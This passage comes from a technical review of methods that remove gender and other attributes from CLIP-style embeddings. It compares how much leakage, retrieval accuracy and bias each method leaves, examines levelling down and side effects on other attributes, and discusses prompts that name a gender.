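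That row is uncertain because each test set has only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and about half of the within-label comparisons involve one of them. TC-LEACE also estimates one of its two directions from about 100 such images. When He and colleagues fitted both edits to the embeddings being released, which removes most of the sampling error, a neural network's within-label AUROC was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE may therefore conceal more than the table shows, but it doesn't stop a nonlinear attacker.

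The case for TC-LEACE is weaker on CelebA, where most pairs are weakly associated. It reduced the loss from comparisons between groups by about two thirds in the most strongly associated third of pairs, but slightly increased it in the least associated third. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

A third edit, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made leakage worse. It uses each patient's attribute label to subtract the average difference between the groups. With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a medical variant of CLIP, it raised a neural network's within-label AUROC for chest tubes from 0.803 to 0.946. The average difference between patients with and without tubes consists largely of signs of a collapsed lung. Subtracting it only from patients with tubes shifts their embeddings away from those of other patients with the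 same diagnosis, which makes them easier to identify. Subtracting the average gender difference only from images of women carries the same risk when gender is associated with occupation.

### When recoverability matters

For an operator who wants fairer search results, measuring the results of actual queries is a better test than a probe's score. The attribute doesn't have to be hidden from every probe, because rankings depend only on dot products with the query, and a pattern that only a neural network can detect need not affect them. Even a linear probe can mislead, since SFID balanced search results but barely hid gender from one.

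A simpler form of the within-label test does matter for fairness. An operator can take photographs of known nurses and compare the women's and men's average scores for the query "a nurse". After global erasure, the conflict described above can push female nurses down the ranking, even though women and men have equal average scores across the whole collection. The check needs occupation labels, such as those in FACET, and has to be repeated for each occupation. TC-LEACE, like SPLINCE, also needs task labels, so it is a poor fit for open-ended search.

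Whether the attribute can be recovered matters more for fairness when someone trains a new model on the edited embeddings, because the new model can learn to use whatever demographic information is left. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained neural networks to predict occupation from the biographies. An edit that kept 350 of 768 dimensions reduced the typical gap in recall between men and women from 15.6 to 10.4 points. Their accuracy fell from 79.5% to 72.7%. This partial erasure narrowed the gap even though a probe could still identify gender with 67.4% accuracy.

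Showing that a new model could use the attribute does not show that it will. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) relates how well a model's embeddings predict demographic attributes to how unequally the model performs across groups, but warns that a model may hold demographic information without relying on it. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that removing all demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a correct diagnosis already carries information about sex. If a classifier gives a diagnosis equally often to two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is. Similarly, if 40% of the women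 and 10% of the men in a dataset were nurses, a classifier that labelled both groups as nurses equally often would have error rates adding up to at least 30 percentage points.

Petersen and colleagues also point out that erasure can require treating similar people differently. If a disease tends to be more severe in one group, matching the groups' embeddings means giving patients with different severity the same embedding.

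Concealment sets a stricter standard, because an attacker chooses the probe. Someone who releases embeddings together with captions or diagnoses should assume that the attacker knows the task label and can train a neural network. The relevant test is a nonlinear probe within each task label, evaluated on people who were not in the fitting data. Its AUROC should be compared with a measured chance level rather than exactly 0.5. He et al. shuffled the attribute labels within each task label in the attacker's training data to see how high an AUROC noise alone could produce, which was about 0.52 on CelebA and 0.58 on the chest X-rays. After every linear edit they tested, a neural network still scored well above these levels. For releases that face such attackers, they suggest nonlinear erasure within each label, or restrictions on who can obtain the embeddings and how they can be used.

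## Measuring the loss in retrieval and zero-shot accuracy

Probes test whether an attribute is gone, but they don't measure how well a search engine still finds the right photographs. An operator can measure that loss by running the same retrieval tests before and after the edit and subtracting the scores. Published measurements of the loss from an edit can differ widely, even for the same method, model and benchmark. Two papers tested SFID on CLIP ResNet-50 with the FACET benchmark, and one found a loss of about one point while the other found a loss of more than eight.

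### Running the comparison

Like the fairness scores, the usefulness scores before and after the edit should come from the same test data and code. The operator should edit whatever the finished system will edit, which may be the text embeddings, the image embeddings or both. It is better to test several removal strengths, such as one, three, five and ten directions, or a quarter, half and all of the component along a single direction. Testing only one would not show whether a milder edit could be nearly as fair and lose less accuracy.

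Each difference also needs an uncertainty interval, which should be calculated from paired results because both versions are tested on the same queries. Suppose unedited CLIP ranks the right photograph first for 590 of 1,000 captions. After the edit, it no longer does so for 30 of these, but it now does for 20 others, a net loss of one percentage point. Treating the two recall scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 2.2 points, so the loss looks like noise. But 950 captions had the same outcome both times, and counting only the 50 that changed gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

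A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the change in any score after attribute removal. It draws queries at random with replacement, computes the score before and after removal on that draw, and records the difference. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

### Removing random directions as a control

Deleting any direction from an embedding loses some information, so part of the measured loss may have nothing to do with gender. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a control for this in research on language models, which is to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions and repeat the test. If the edit does more damage than random deletion, it removed directions that matter for the task. Otherwise, the loss is no evidence that the task depended on the attribute.

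The random baseline should remove as many directions as INLP does, which can be more than the number of rounds because each round can remove one direction per class. Five rounds on FairFace's seven race categories could therefore require 35 random directions.

Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) ran such a control on CLIP in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, repeating the random deletion 500 times. They measured how often the correct ImageNet class was among the model's top five predictions.

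| Model | Directions deleted | Unedited | Random directions | Directions with the least variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 91.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 83.9% | 88.4% |

Removing fourteen random directions barely reduces CLIP's accuracy, so if removing five gender directions lowers it by several points, the number of directions is unlikely to be the reason. But the last column shows a weakness of this control. Deleting directions along which embeddings hardly vary has almost no effect on accuracy, and embeddings probably vary more than average along directions that separate men from women. A stricter control would also match the total variance removed.

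A single draw of random directions isn't enough to measure the loss. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a language model's representations and found that, depending on the draw, three directions could perform as well as the full set or far worse.

The choice of erasure method also affects the result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletion hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases. This did not happen with LEACE or mean projection, presumably because they delete far fewer directions. A second control in the study gives the attribute back to the edited model as an explicit input. If performance recovers, the missing attribute caused the loss; otherwise, the edit destroyed something else. Models edited with LEACE or mean projection recovered better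 than INLP-edited models in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues report no random-direction control for SPD, so their results don't show how much of the change in accuracy is specific to gender.

### Head-to-head results for CLIP

Zhao and colleagues compare four earlier methods with SPD set to remove five directions. These are their results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with standard deviations for skew.

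| Method | FACET accuracy | FACET parity gap | Flickr30K Recall@1 | Flickr30K Skew@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.17% | 11.60 | 58.91% | 0.172 ± 0.099 |
| DeAR | 50.09% | 10.37 | 59.46% | 0.139 ± 0.091 |
| CLIP-clip | 51.56% | 10.80 | 57.66% | 0.092 ± 0.093 |
| Prompt-based edit | 51.96% | 10.56 | 58.86% | 0.150 ± 0.110 |
| SFID | 52.14% | 10.15 | 58.53% | 0.074 ± 0.062 |
| SPD | 51.29% | 9.94 | 59.68% | 0.070 ± 0.057 |

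SPD lowered classification accuracy by 0.88 points and the parity gap by 1.66. The bootstrap standard deviations are about 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for the gap. If the two rows were independent, neither change would be clearly distinguishable from zero. A paired analysis might show whether either change is.

The skew results come from ten runs on different subsets of images. SPD's lead over SFID is 0.0045, and the standard deviation of SPD's score is more than twelve times that. If the runs are independent, the standard error of their average is about a third of the standard deviation. The fall from 0.172 to 0.070 is therefore nearly three standard errors and probably real, but these results don't establish a ranking of SPD, SFID and CLIP-clip.

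SPD raised Recall@1 by 0.77 points. This is plausible because the test captions don't mention gender, so the gender information in an image embedding may mostly be a distraction. But SPD lowered Recall@1 by 0.3 points for CLIP ResNet-50 and by 1.6 points for XVLM. CLIP-clip lowered it by 4.8 points for XVLM.

The comparison in the table is also less direct than it appears. Every row except SPD's matches the results Jung and colleagues published earlier, down to the last digit of the standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues therefore seem to have copied these rows instead of rerunning the methods, and may have tested SPD on different subsets. Jung and colleagues also attribute the row of prompt-based results to Chuang's projection, while Zhao and colleagues attribute the same numbers to Berg's learned prompts.

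### One point or eight on the same benchmark

Zhao and colleagues report that SFID lowers CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy on FACET from 51.9% to 50.9%. *A Closed-Form Solution* retested SFID and other methods on the same model and benchmark and found much larger losses. It reports macro F1, given here as percentages, for CLIP and BLIP, another vision-language model.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | BLIP |
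|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.2 | 70.8 | 68.4 |
| SFID | 50.8 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| FairerCLIP | 50.7 | 69.8 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 50.5 | 69.0 | 60.3 |
| Chuang's plain projection | 47.8 | 68.6 | 58.3 |
| Chuang's calibrated projection | 49.6 | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| The paper's own method | 58.6 | 70.7 | 68.4 |

Part of the disagreement could come from the metric. For each class, F1 combines the images the model correctly assigns to the class (TP), those it wrongly assigns to it (FP) and those it misses (FN). Macro F1 is the plain average over $K$ classes:

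$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2\,\text{TP}_k}{2\,\text{TP}_k+\text{FP}_k+\text{FN}_k}.$$

Macro F1 weights every occupation equally, whereas overall accuracy weights every image equally. For example, a model tested on 950 photographs of soldiers and 50 of gardeners might correctly classify 900 soldiers and 40 gardeners before an edit, and 905 soldiers and 25 gardeners afterwards, with the rest misclassified as the other occupation. Accuracy falls from 94% to 93%, but macro F1 falls from 77.0 to 69.0, because F1 for gardeners drops from 57 to 42.

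The retest excluded rare occupations, which weakens this explanation. *A Closed-Form Solution* dropped every class with fewer than 1,000 images, leaving 18 of FACET's 52 occupations and 26,834 images, an average of about 1,500 per class. Jung and colleagues kept all 52 occupations, but the rare classes could barely affect their metric. The retest's metric would have given those classes full weight if they had been included.

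The basic prompt template doesn't explain the gap either, since both papers use "a photo of a/an" followed by the class name. Retrieval results disagree similarly, although both papers measure recall. On Flickr30K with ResNet-50, SFID lowered Recall@5 by 0.8 points in Jung and colleagues' test and by 3.6 in the retest. The choice of images may matter here. *A Closed-Form Solution* kept only photographs of one person with a gendered caption, then replaced the gendered word with "person". Its 3,079 captions probably resemble one another more than the captions of 1,000 ordinary photographs do, so a small change in similarity can more easily put the wrong image first.

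The F1 table suggests another cause. SFID overwrites coordinates, FairerCLIP trains nonlinear functions and PRISM learns a projection, yet their ResNet-50 scores are within 0.3 points of one another, and all are more than eight points below the unedited model. With ViT-L/14, the same methods lose only one or two points. Something the ResNet-50 runs shared, such as preprocessing or the handling of the embeddings, could have caused much of the loss. This is conjecture, and the paper describes no such problem. Testing it would require computing accuracy and macro F1 from the same predictions, on both sets of classes.

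Until then, "about one point" and "about eight points" are results of particular test set-ups, and neither is a reliable estimate for a new collection.

### Combining accuracy and skew in one score

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* calls it over-debiasing when an edit reduces bias but badly damages the match between images and texts. Its evaluation protocol combines the two in a score called ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation), the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and a fairness term:

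$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{acc}}+\dfrac{1}{\exp(-\text{MaxSkew})}}.$$

With ViT-B/16, Chuang's calibrated projection lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.161 and ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. The ABLE score, which combines the two measures, fell only from 73.9 to 73.8 because the reduction in skew nearly offset the loss of accuracy. The paper's own method lost only 0.3 points of accuracy and had an ABLE score of 78.4.

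ABLE contains a value judgement that its users may not notice. Near CLIP's starting values, a reduction of 0.01 in MaxSkew counts as much as about 0.6 points of ImageNet accuracy. The same reduction lowers the leading gender's share of the results by about 0.6 percentage points, so one point of that share counts roughly as much as one point of accuracy. A medical image library and a stock-photo site are unlikely to want the same weighting.

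ABLE also can't be used to compare different models. The unedited ViT-L/14 scores 79.1, higher than the edited ViT-B/16, even though it is more biased (a MaxSkew of 0.185 versus 0.080), because the larger model is more accurate on ImageNet.

The second part of the protocol, which fits the edit on one set of faces and tests it on others, is more useful. For example, when CLIP-clip was applied to ViT-B/32 using coordinates selected on UTKFace, it increased gender skew on FairFace (MaxSkew rose from 0.138 to 0.253) and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points.

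Han and colleagues later used ABLE for their gated method and report that the score rose from 67.0 to 77.4 for age. That score uses skew on UTKFace, the dataset that supplied the group labels. On FairFace, age MaxSkew fell only from 0.657 to 0.641, and the same formula gives a rise from 58.9 to 60.3. A combined score should therefore use skew from a dataset that was not used to fit the edit.

### Who gains when a gap narrows

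A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse. The second case is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it takes something valuable from one group without directly benefiting the other. On this view, people have a reason to accept levelling down only if they value equality above everything else or can point to indirect benefits.

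Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, turn the objection into a test, which an intervention passes if it raises no group's error above the baseline. They sort the possible outcomes into four zones: both groups improve, the worse-off group gains at the other's expense, both get worse, or only the better-off group gains.

Their results include SFID on CLIP. They print the worse-off group's accuracy and the gap, and adding the two gives the better-off group's accuracy.

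| Task and groups | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, by gender | 67.4% → 66.4% | 83.4% → 80.1% | 16.0 → 13.7 |
| Waterbirds: bird type, by background | 74.5% → 72.8% | 81.6% → 78.6% | 7.0 → 5.8 |
| UTKFace: gender, by race | 95.9% → 96.0% | 97.8% → 97.6% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| FairFace: race, by gender | 57.2% → 51.6% | 57.5% → 54.0% | 0.3 → 2.4 |

On CelebA, the accuracy gap between genders narrowed by 2.3 points because both genders lost accuracy and the one with higher accuracy lost more. Waterbirds shows the same pattern. On UTKFace, the group with lower accuracy gained about a tenth of a point. On FairFace, both groups lost accuracy and the gap widened.

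This check isn't possible with Zhao and colleagues' FACET results because they don't include accuracy by gender. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, so if it fell by 0.88 points, accuracy for at least one gender fell by at least 0.88 points. The smaller parity gap isn't enough to determine which one.

Levelling down works differently in search. The top 100 has a fixed number of places, so women gain any that men lose, and a better Skew@100 redistributes places between them. The results can still become less relevant for everyone. An operator can check this by splitting Recall@K by the gender of the person in the matching photograph. If recall falls for images of both women and men, search has become worse for both, even though the top results are better balanced.

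The objection is also weaker when the two groups' losses are tiny and the gain in balance is large. Under a strict no-harm rule, a loss of 0.1 points would disqualify an edit that halves the skew. An operator can allow a small tolerance for loss, but should set it before seeing the results.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Testing several removal strengths gives a curve of usefulness against bias. The retrieval test of SPD by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, which used CLIP ResNet-50 on Flickr30K, covers one, three, five, seven and ten directions.

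| Directions removed | Recall@1 | Skew@100 | Recall lost since the previous row | Skew removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.24% | 0.188 | – | – |
| 1 | 57.11% | 0.161 | 0.13 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 57.04% | 0.153 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 56.97% | 0.118 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 55.47% | 0.117 | 1.50 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 55.32% | 0.117 | 0.15 | 0.000 |

There is no reason to choose a setting if another does better on both recall and skew. This rules out removing ten directions, which is slightly worse than removing seven on recall and, before rounding, on skew. For the remaining settings, the last two columns show the loss from each further step. The loss is almost zero up to five directions. Going from five to seven lowers recall by 1.5 points and barely reduces skew.

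Recall varies little between runs, so the drop after five directions is well established. But skew is noisy, and the apparent improvement from three directions to five is smaller than its standard error. Five is a sensible upper limit, though three might be just as fair.

An operator can first decide how much loss is acceptable, for example at most half a point of recall both overall and for each gender, and then choose the setting with the lowest skew that meets the limit. In this table, the overall limit allows up to five directions. This method is easier to explain to the people affected than a combined score such as ABLE, because the limit is explicit.

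The same approach makes comparisons between methods fairer. If one method has less skew and the other has better recall at their default settings, the difference may only reflect how strongly each was set to edit the embeddings. Comparing skew at equal recall avoids this. The skew measurement also needs checking. On MS-COCO, *A Closed-Form Solution* measures skew in the top 1,000 of 1,368 images. Every result list therefore contains almost three quarters of the collection, so even a badly biased ranking can't have very high skew.

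The operator should choose the setting on one set of images and report the results on another, because the best point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance. This effect can be large, as Tan and colleagues showed when they tested DFR, a method for training classifiers, on seven datasets. DFR improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation images used to select the models, but on only two when measured on the test images.

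## What happens to other attributes and to requests that name a group

An edit can leave recall and ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged and still do damage that neither score measures. Removing gender may make search results more skewed by race or age. It may also break searches for "a woman firefighter" or for people with beards. Zhao and colleagues' probe tests already showed some sign of this, since removing ten race directions also hid much of the information about gender.

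### How projection can strengthen another association

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wring Out the Bias* that projection tends to strengthen biases on unconsidered attributes, meaning those the edit does not target, such as age when an operator removes gender. Walter Gerych also led the work on BendVLM.

Let $v$ be a query's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let $Pv$ be its component along the removed directions, so that projection leaves $v-Pv$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be vectors of length 1 for "old" and "young". Before the edit, the query's lean towards "old" is

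$$b=v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2=v\cdot(d_1-d_2).$$

Subtracting $Pv$ from the query subtracts $(Pv)\cdot(d_1-d_2)$ from the lean. Cosine similarity then divides the result by the length of the edited query. If $Pv$ has length $s$, that length is $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ by Pythagoras' theorem, so the new lean is

$$b'=\underbrace{\frac{b}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}}_{\text{scaling term}}-\underbrace{\frac{(Pv)\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}}_{\text{altering term}}.$$

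The scaling term is always further from zero than $b$, because the edit shortened the query. The altering term depends on what the edit removed. If the gender component of "nurse" leaned towards "old", removing it pushes the query towards "young", and this push may outweigh the effect of scaling. If the removed directions are at right angles to the age directions, the altering term is zero and the query's age lean can only grow.

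The four-number "nurse" example, with coordinates for person, gender, age and job, isolates the effect of rescaling. Removing the whole span of the "female" and "male" prompts turned (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7) into (0, 0, 0.1, 0.7), which has a length of about 0.71. Scaling it back to length 1 gives (0, 0, 0.14, 0.99). This raises similarity to the age axis from 0.10 to 0.14, although the removal itself did not change the age coordinate, and raises similarity to the job axis by the same factor. Removing only the difference between the prompts shortens the query less, so the age similarity rises only to 0.12.

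### Rotation instead of projection

WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), the alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, replaces the removed component with a neutral one of the same length:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+s\,w.$$

The vector $w$ has length 1, lies in the span of the group vectors and has the same cosine similarity to each of them. If the columns of $A$ are the group vectors, $w$ points along $A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The edited query keeps its length of 1, so the scaling term disappears. Any attribute at right angles to the group vectors keeps exactly the same association.

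In the "nurse" example, $w$ is the person axis, since "female" and "male" both have a person coordinate of 0.8 and differ only in gender. The removed component has a length of 0.707, so WRING produces (0.707, 0, 0.1, 0.7). Age and job are unchanged, and the query is equally similar to "female" and "male", but the person coordinate rises from 0.5 to 0.707. As a result, the query's similarity to a portrait that shows nothing about the sitter's job, (1, 0, 0, 0), rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The portrait now ranks above the photograph of medical equipment, which stays at 0.70. This may be harmless or even helpful in a search for nurses, but it changes the query's meaning in a way that a gender or age score would not detect.

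When the attributes overlap, WRING can also change an unconsidered one. The lean towards "old" becomes

$$b+(s\,w-Pv)\cdot(d_1-d_2).$$

Gerych and colleagues describe the part with $w$ as a dampening term that works against the altering term. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because $w$ depends only on the gender vectors and could point towards either age group.

### What the scaling can and cannot change

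The scaling term matters less for search than one would expect from the derivation. Rescaling a query doesn't change the order of the photographs, so it has no effect on the top ten results.

Removing gender can still make a ranking more skewed by race, for a different reason. Suppose half the people in a collection belong to group A and half to group B, and group A's scores for some query average 0.01 higher. Gender raises half the scores in each group by 0.01 and lowers the other half by the same amount. Everything else adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. Group A then fills about 82% of the top tenth of the ranking. Without the gender term it fills about 87%, because the difference between A and B is unchanged but now accounts for more of the variation in the scores. Rotation avoids this only if the component it adds varies enough between photographs to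 make up for the variation it removed.

Rescaling prompts to length 1 after projection can change zero-shot classification, which compares several prompts for the same image. Suppose that after projection an image has a dot product of 0.12 with the prompt for dark hair and 0.14 with the prompt for blond hair. If projection shortened the prompts to lengths 0.6 and 0.8, respectively, rescaling them gives dot products of 0.20 and 0.175, and the decision switches from blond to dark. An operator can prevent this change by not rescaling the prompts or by using WRING, which keeps their lengths equal.

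### What the experiments measured

Gerych and colleagues used three versions of CLIP to rank faces from FairFace and CelebA and dogs from the Spawrious dataset. They removed one attribute, such as gender, and measured the imbalance in another, such as race, for queries like "bossy" or "exotic". They defined imbalance as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the collection. This measure depends only on the ranking, so the scaling term cannot explain any change in it.

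The main charts plot the size of the change without its sign. If an imbalance starts at 10 points, a fall to 8 and a rise to 12 both appear as a 20% change. Random variation between runs also counts as change. The charts therefore show that projection disturbs other attributes more than WRING does, but not that it makes their biases worse. An appendix gives the signed changes, and the table shows those for directions found from images, apparently in per cent.

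| Model | Target imbalance, unedited | Target imbalance, projection | Target imbalance, WRING | Change in other attribute, projection | Change in other attribute, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7 ± 17.4 | +0.4 ± 4.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8 ± 20.5 | −1.5 ± 3.4 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3 ± 16.4 | +1.6 ± 2.4 |

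Both methods removed about the same amount of target bias. On average, projection increased the imbalance in the other attribute, clearly with the two OpenAI models and only slightly with the third, though the results vary widely between settings. We can learn little from the directions found from text, because neither method reduced the target imbalance much with them, and both methods increased it in two of the three models.

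On CelebA with ViT-L/14, removing race changed the gender imbalance for queries about behaviour by 20.5 points on average. The imbalance had been 17.7 points and cannot fall below zero, so it must have grown to about 38 points. WRING changed it by 0.5 points. Removing gender changed the racial imbalance on CelebA by at most 4.1 points on average. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP to sort the faces into "white" and "black", and sorting errors may have mixed some gender into the race directions.

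If scaling isn't the cause, a likely cause is again that projecting out the span of the group vectors removes more than projecting out the difference between them. With image directions, each group vector is the average embedding of that group's photographs, so the span includes whatever all the photographs share. Suppose the averages for two groups have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and a query has similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 to them. The query's component along their shared direction is then about 0.248. Projecting out the span deletes this component. WRING sets it to 0.250, and projecting out only the difference between the averages leaves it at 0.248, so these two edits are practically the same.

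On these invented but plausible numbers, an ordinary projection along the difference would do nearly as well as WRING. The same numbers give a scaling factor of only 1.03. BendVLM's second step is a projection of this kind, and LEACE also removes only the difference for two groups. Gerych and colleagues' main comparison does not include such a projection with image directions, so their results are better evidence against deleting whole spans than against projection in general.

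### Accuracy for groups the edit did not target

Gerych and colleagues also classified hair colour on CelebA after removing gender and measured accuracy for groups defined by four attributes. Each cell gives the lowest group accuracy in per cent, followed by the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Method | Gender (target) | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.78 / 17.02 | 87.42 / 1.57 | 86.36 / 5.30 | 85.88 / 5.04 |
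| Projection | 78.89 / 11.87 | 85.14 / 5.05 | 85.30 / 6.36 | 84.55 / 7.33 |
| WRING | 80.56 / 9.24 | 85.59 / 4.07 | 85.00 / 8.88 | 85.22 / 5.22 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.78 / 11.71 | 82.66 / 13.49 | 83.33 / 12.75 | 84.21 / 13.47 |

Every method widened the gap for every attribute it did not target. The age gap grew from 1.57 points to 4.07 with WRING, 5.05 with projection and 13.49 with FairerCLIP. So a classifier that looks much fairer by gender can be less fair by age, which only a separate check on age would show. WRING did better than projection on age and nose shape but worse on skin tone, where its gap was 8.88 points, compared with 6.36 for projection.

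The gap does not seem to be the usual difference between average and worst-group accuracy, because the two numbers in each cell would then add up to the same average across a row, and they don't. If it is instead the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, most of WRING's extra skin-tone gap comes from the best-off group, whose accuracy rises from 91.7% to 93.9%, while the worst-off group's accuracy falls by 1.4 points.

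Small differences in this table mean little. The gender accuracies in the first three rows match 131, 142 and 145 correct answers out of 180, the number of blond men in the CelebA test set. If blond men are the worst-off group, WRING classified only three more photographs correctly than projection did. The paper gives no error margins for these figures.

Rotation can also lower accuracy on the task itself. In a test on clothing photographs, the figures in *Wring Out the Bias* are mixed, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently maintained. With the LAION-trained model and image directions, removing colour with WRING lowered accuracy for tops from 81.3% to 63.2%, while projection lowered it to 77.1%. With ViT-B/32 and text directions, removing season with WRING lowered it from 43.8% to 14.1%.

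### Prompts that name a gender

WRING doesn't solve the problem of queries that name a group. It makes an edited query equally similar to every group, so if an operator applies WRING to "a woman firefighter", the word "woman" loses its effect, as it does under a full projection.

Most measurements of this failure come from image generation, where errors are easy to count. Jung and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and CoDi to generate pictures for 83 occupations, with prompts such as "a photo of a man who works as a nurse". They then used another model, BLIP-2, to classify each picture as showing a man or a woman. Zhao and colleagues later added results for SPD. For prompts that refer only to "a person", the last column gives the average share of the more common gender among ten pictures.

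| Method | Wrong gender, SDXL | Wrong gender, CoDi | More common gender, neutral prompts, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.35% | 5.54% | 83.25% |
| DeAR | 44.64% | 5.42% | 99.88% |
| CLIP-clip | 2.11% | 5.00% | 82.05% |
| Prompt-based edit | 42.53% | 41.99% | 82.77% |
| SFID with neutral values | 0.96% | 4.64% | 81.57% |
| SFID with values for the requested gender | 0.84% | 2.59% | 81.57% |
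| SPD | 0.78% | 2.53% | 78.66% |

The prompt-based edit got the requested gender wrong almost as often as a generator that ignored the request, which would be wrong about half the time if the prompts asked equally often for men and women. With SDXL, the error rates for men and women differed by 39.7 points, with errors on about 62% of prompts for one gender and about 23% for the other. The edit barely improved results on neutral prompts.

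However, the table does not compare the methods fairly, because not all of them were designed for this use. The clearest example is the prompt-based edit, which is Chuang and colleagues' projection despite Zhao and colleagues' label. Chuang and colleagues leave $P_0$ out of their image-generation method because they want to balance gender rather than eliminate it, and they test that method only on neutral prompts. Jung and colleagues do not specify which version they ran.

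Omitting $P_0$ would probably not have prevented the failure on explicit prompts. Chuang and colleagues report that calibration alone reduces the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt from 0.54 to 0.16 for professions it was not fitted to. They also propose the matrix as a standard step for any prompt, including those that name a gender. The failure is therefore a real limit of the method, though 42.5% may overstate it.

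DeAR's result is less informative about DeAR itself, because the method was designed to edit image embeddings and Jung and colleagues extended it to other parts of the generators. With SDXL, it produced almost only one gender whatever the prompt said. Prompts for one gender failed about 89% of the time and prompts for the other almost never failed, which averages to the 44.64% in the table. Jung and colleagues also had to adapt CLIP-clip, by filling its deleted coordinates with zeros.

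SFID gets its best result on explicit prompts, which name a gender, by inserting values for that gender. This adds gender information instead of removing it, and the system has to know which gender the prompt names. SFID's error rate on CoDi is 2.59% with these values and 4.64% with neutral ones.

SPD's 0.78% is harder to interpret because there is no obvious reason for SPD to produce fewer errors than the unedited model. Its formula gives every prompt the same component along the removed directions, which should weaken the distinction between "a man" and "a woman" or at best leave it intact in the other directions. Zhao and colleagues follow Jung and colleagues' set-up, so they may also have inserted values for the requested gender, but they don't describe doing so.

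SPD also changes the results of neutral prompts only slightly. It lowers the average share of the more common gender from 83% to 79%, while ten pictures with equal odds of either gender would average about 62%. SPD may therefore also be too weak to damage explicit prompts.

### Checking the failure with human labels

BLIP-2 can misjudge gender, so two studies that used human annotators are a useful check. The first is the *SANER* test described earlier, in which Chuang's projection often led to the wrong gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* repeated the test with the same version of Stable Diffusion. It selected the five explicit prompts with the worst match between prompt and pictures, according to CLIP, and had three annotators check the 500 pictures.

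| Method | Correct gender, five worst prompts | CLIP score, all explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Plain projection | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| The paper's own method | 74.6% | 24.2 |

The unedited model scores only 75.4% here but 100% in *SANER*, presumably because these are the hardest prompts. Both studies found a large drop under Chuang's projection, so the failure doesn't depend on BLIP-2's labels.

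The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell by about a quarter even for the method that kept gender almost as accurate as before. Something else may therefore have got worse, such as the occupation or the quality of the picture, but the score doesn't show what.

### Explicit queries in search

Retrieval studies seldom test queries that name a group, although the test is simple. An operator can search FACET for "a woman firefighter" and "a man firefighter" and count how many of the top results show a firefighter of the requested gender. The two counts are best read together. If the edited system returns women who aren't firefighters, the embeddings have kept gender but lost the occupation. If it returns mostly male firefighters for both queries, the word "woman" has little or no effect on the results.

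BendVLM suggests exempting explicit queries from the edit, but this works only if the stored image embeddings still contain gender. If gender has been projected out of the images, an unedited query for "a woman firefighter" can't match them on gender any better than an edited query would. An operator who edits the images also needs to keep the original vectors and use them for explicit queries.

The exemption also needs a rule for recognising explicit queries. "Woman" and "male" are easy to catch, but "nun", "bride" and "grandmother" also specify a gender, and "pregnant" and "bearded" describe traits closely tied to one. If a word list misses these terms, queries that use them get the full edit.

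### Building a list of related concepts

Few studies of CLIP editing audit what happens to related concepts. Their test queries are mostly occupations, activities, adjectives and rewritten captions, which rarely mention pregnancy, religious dress or family relationships. Gerych and colleagues include "handicap" and "disfigured" among their appearance queries, but they measure the demographic balance of the results, not whether the search still finds people with a disability or a facial difference.

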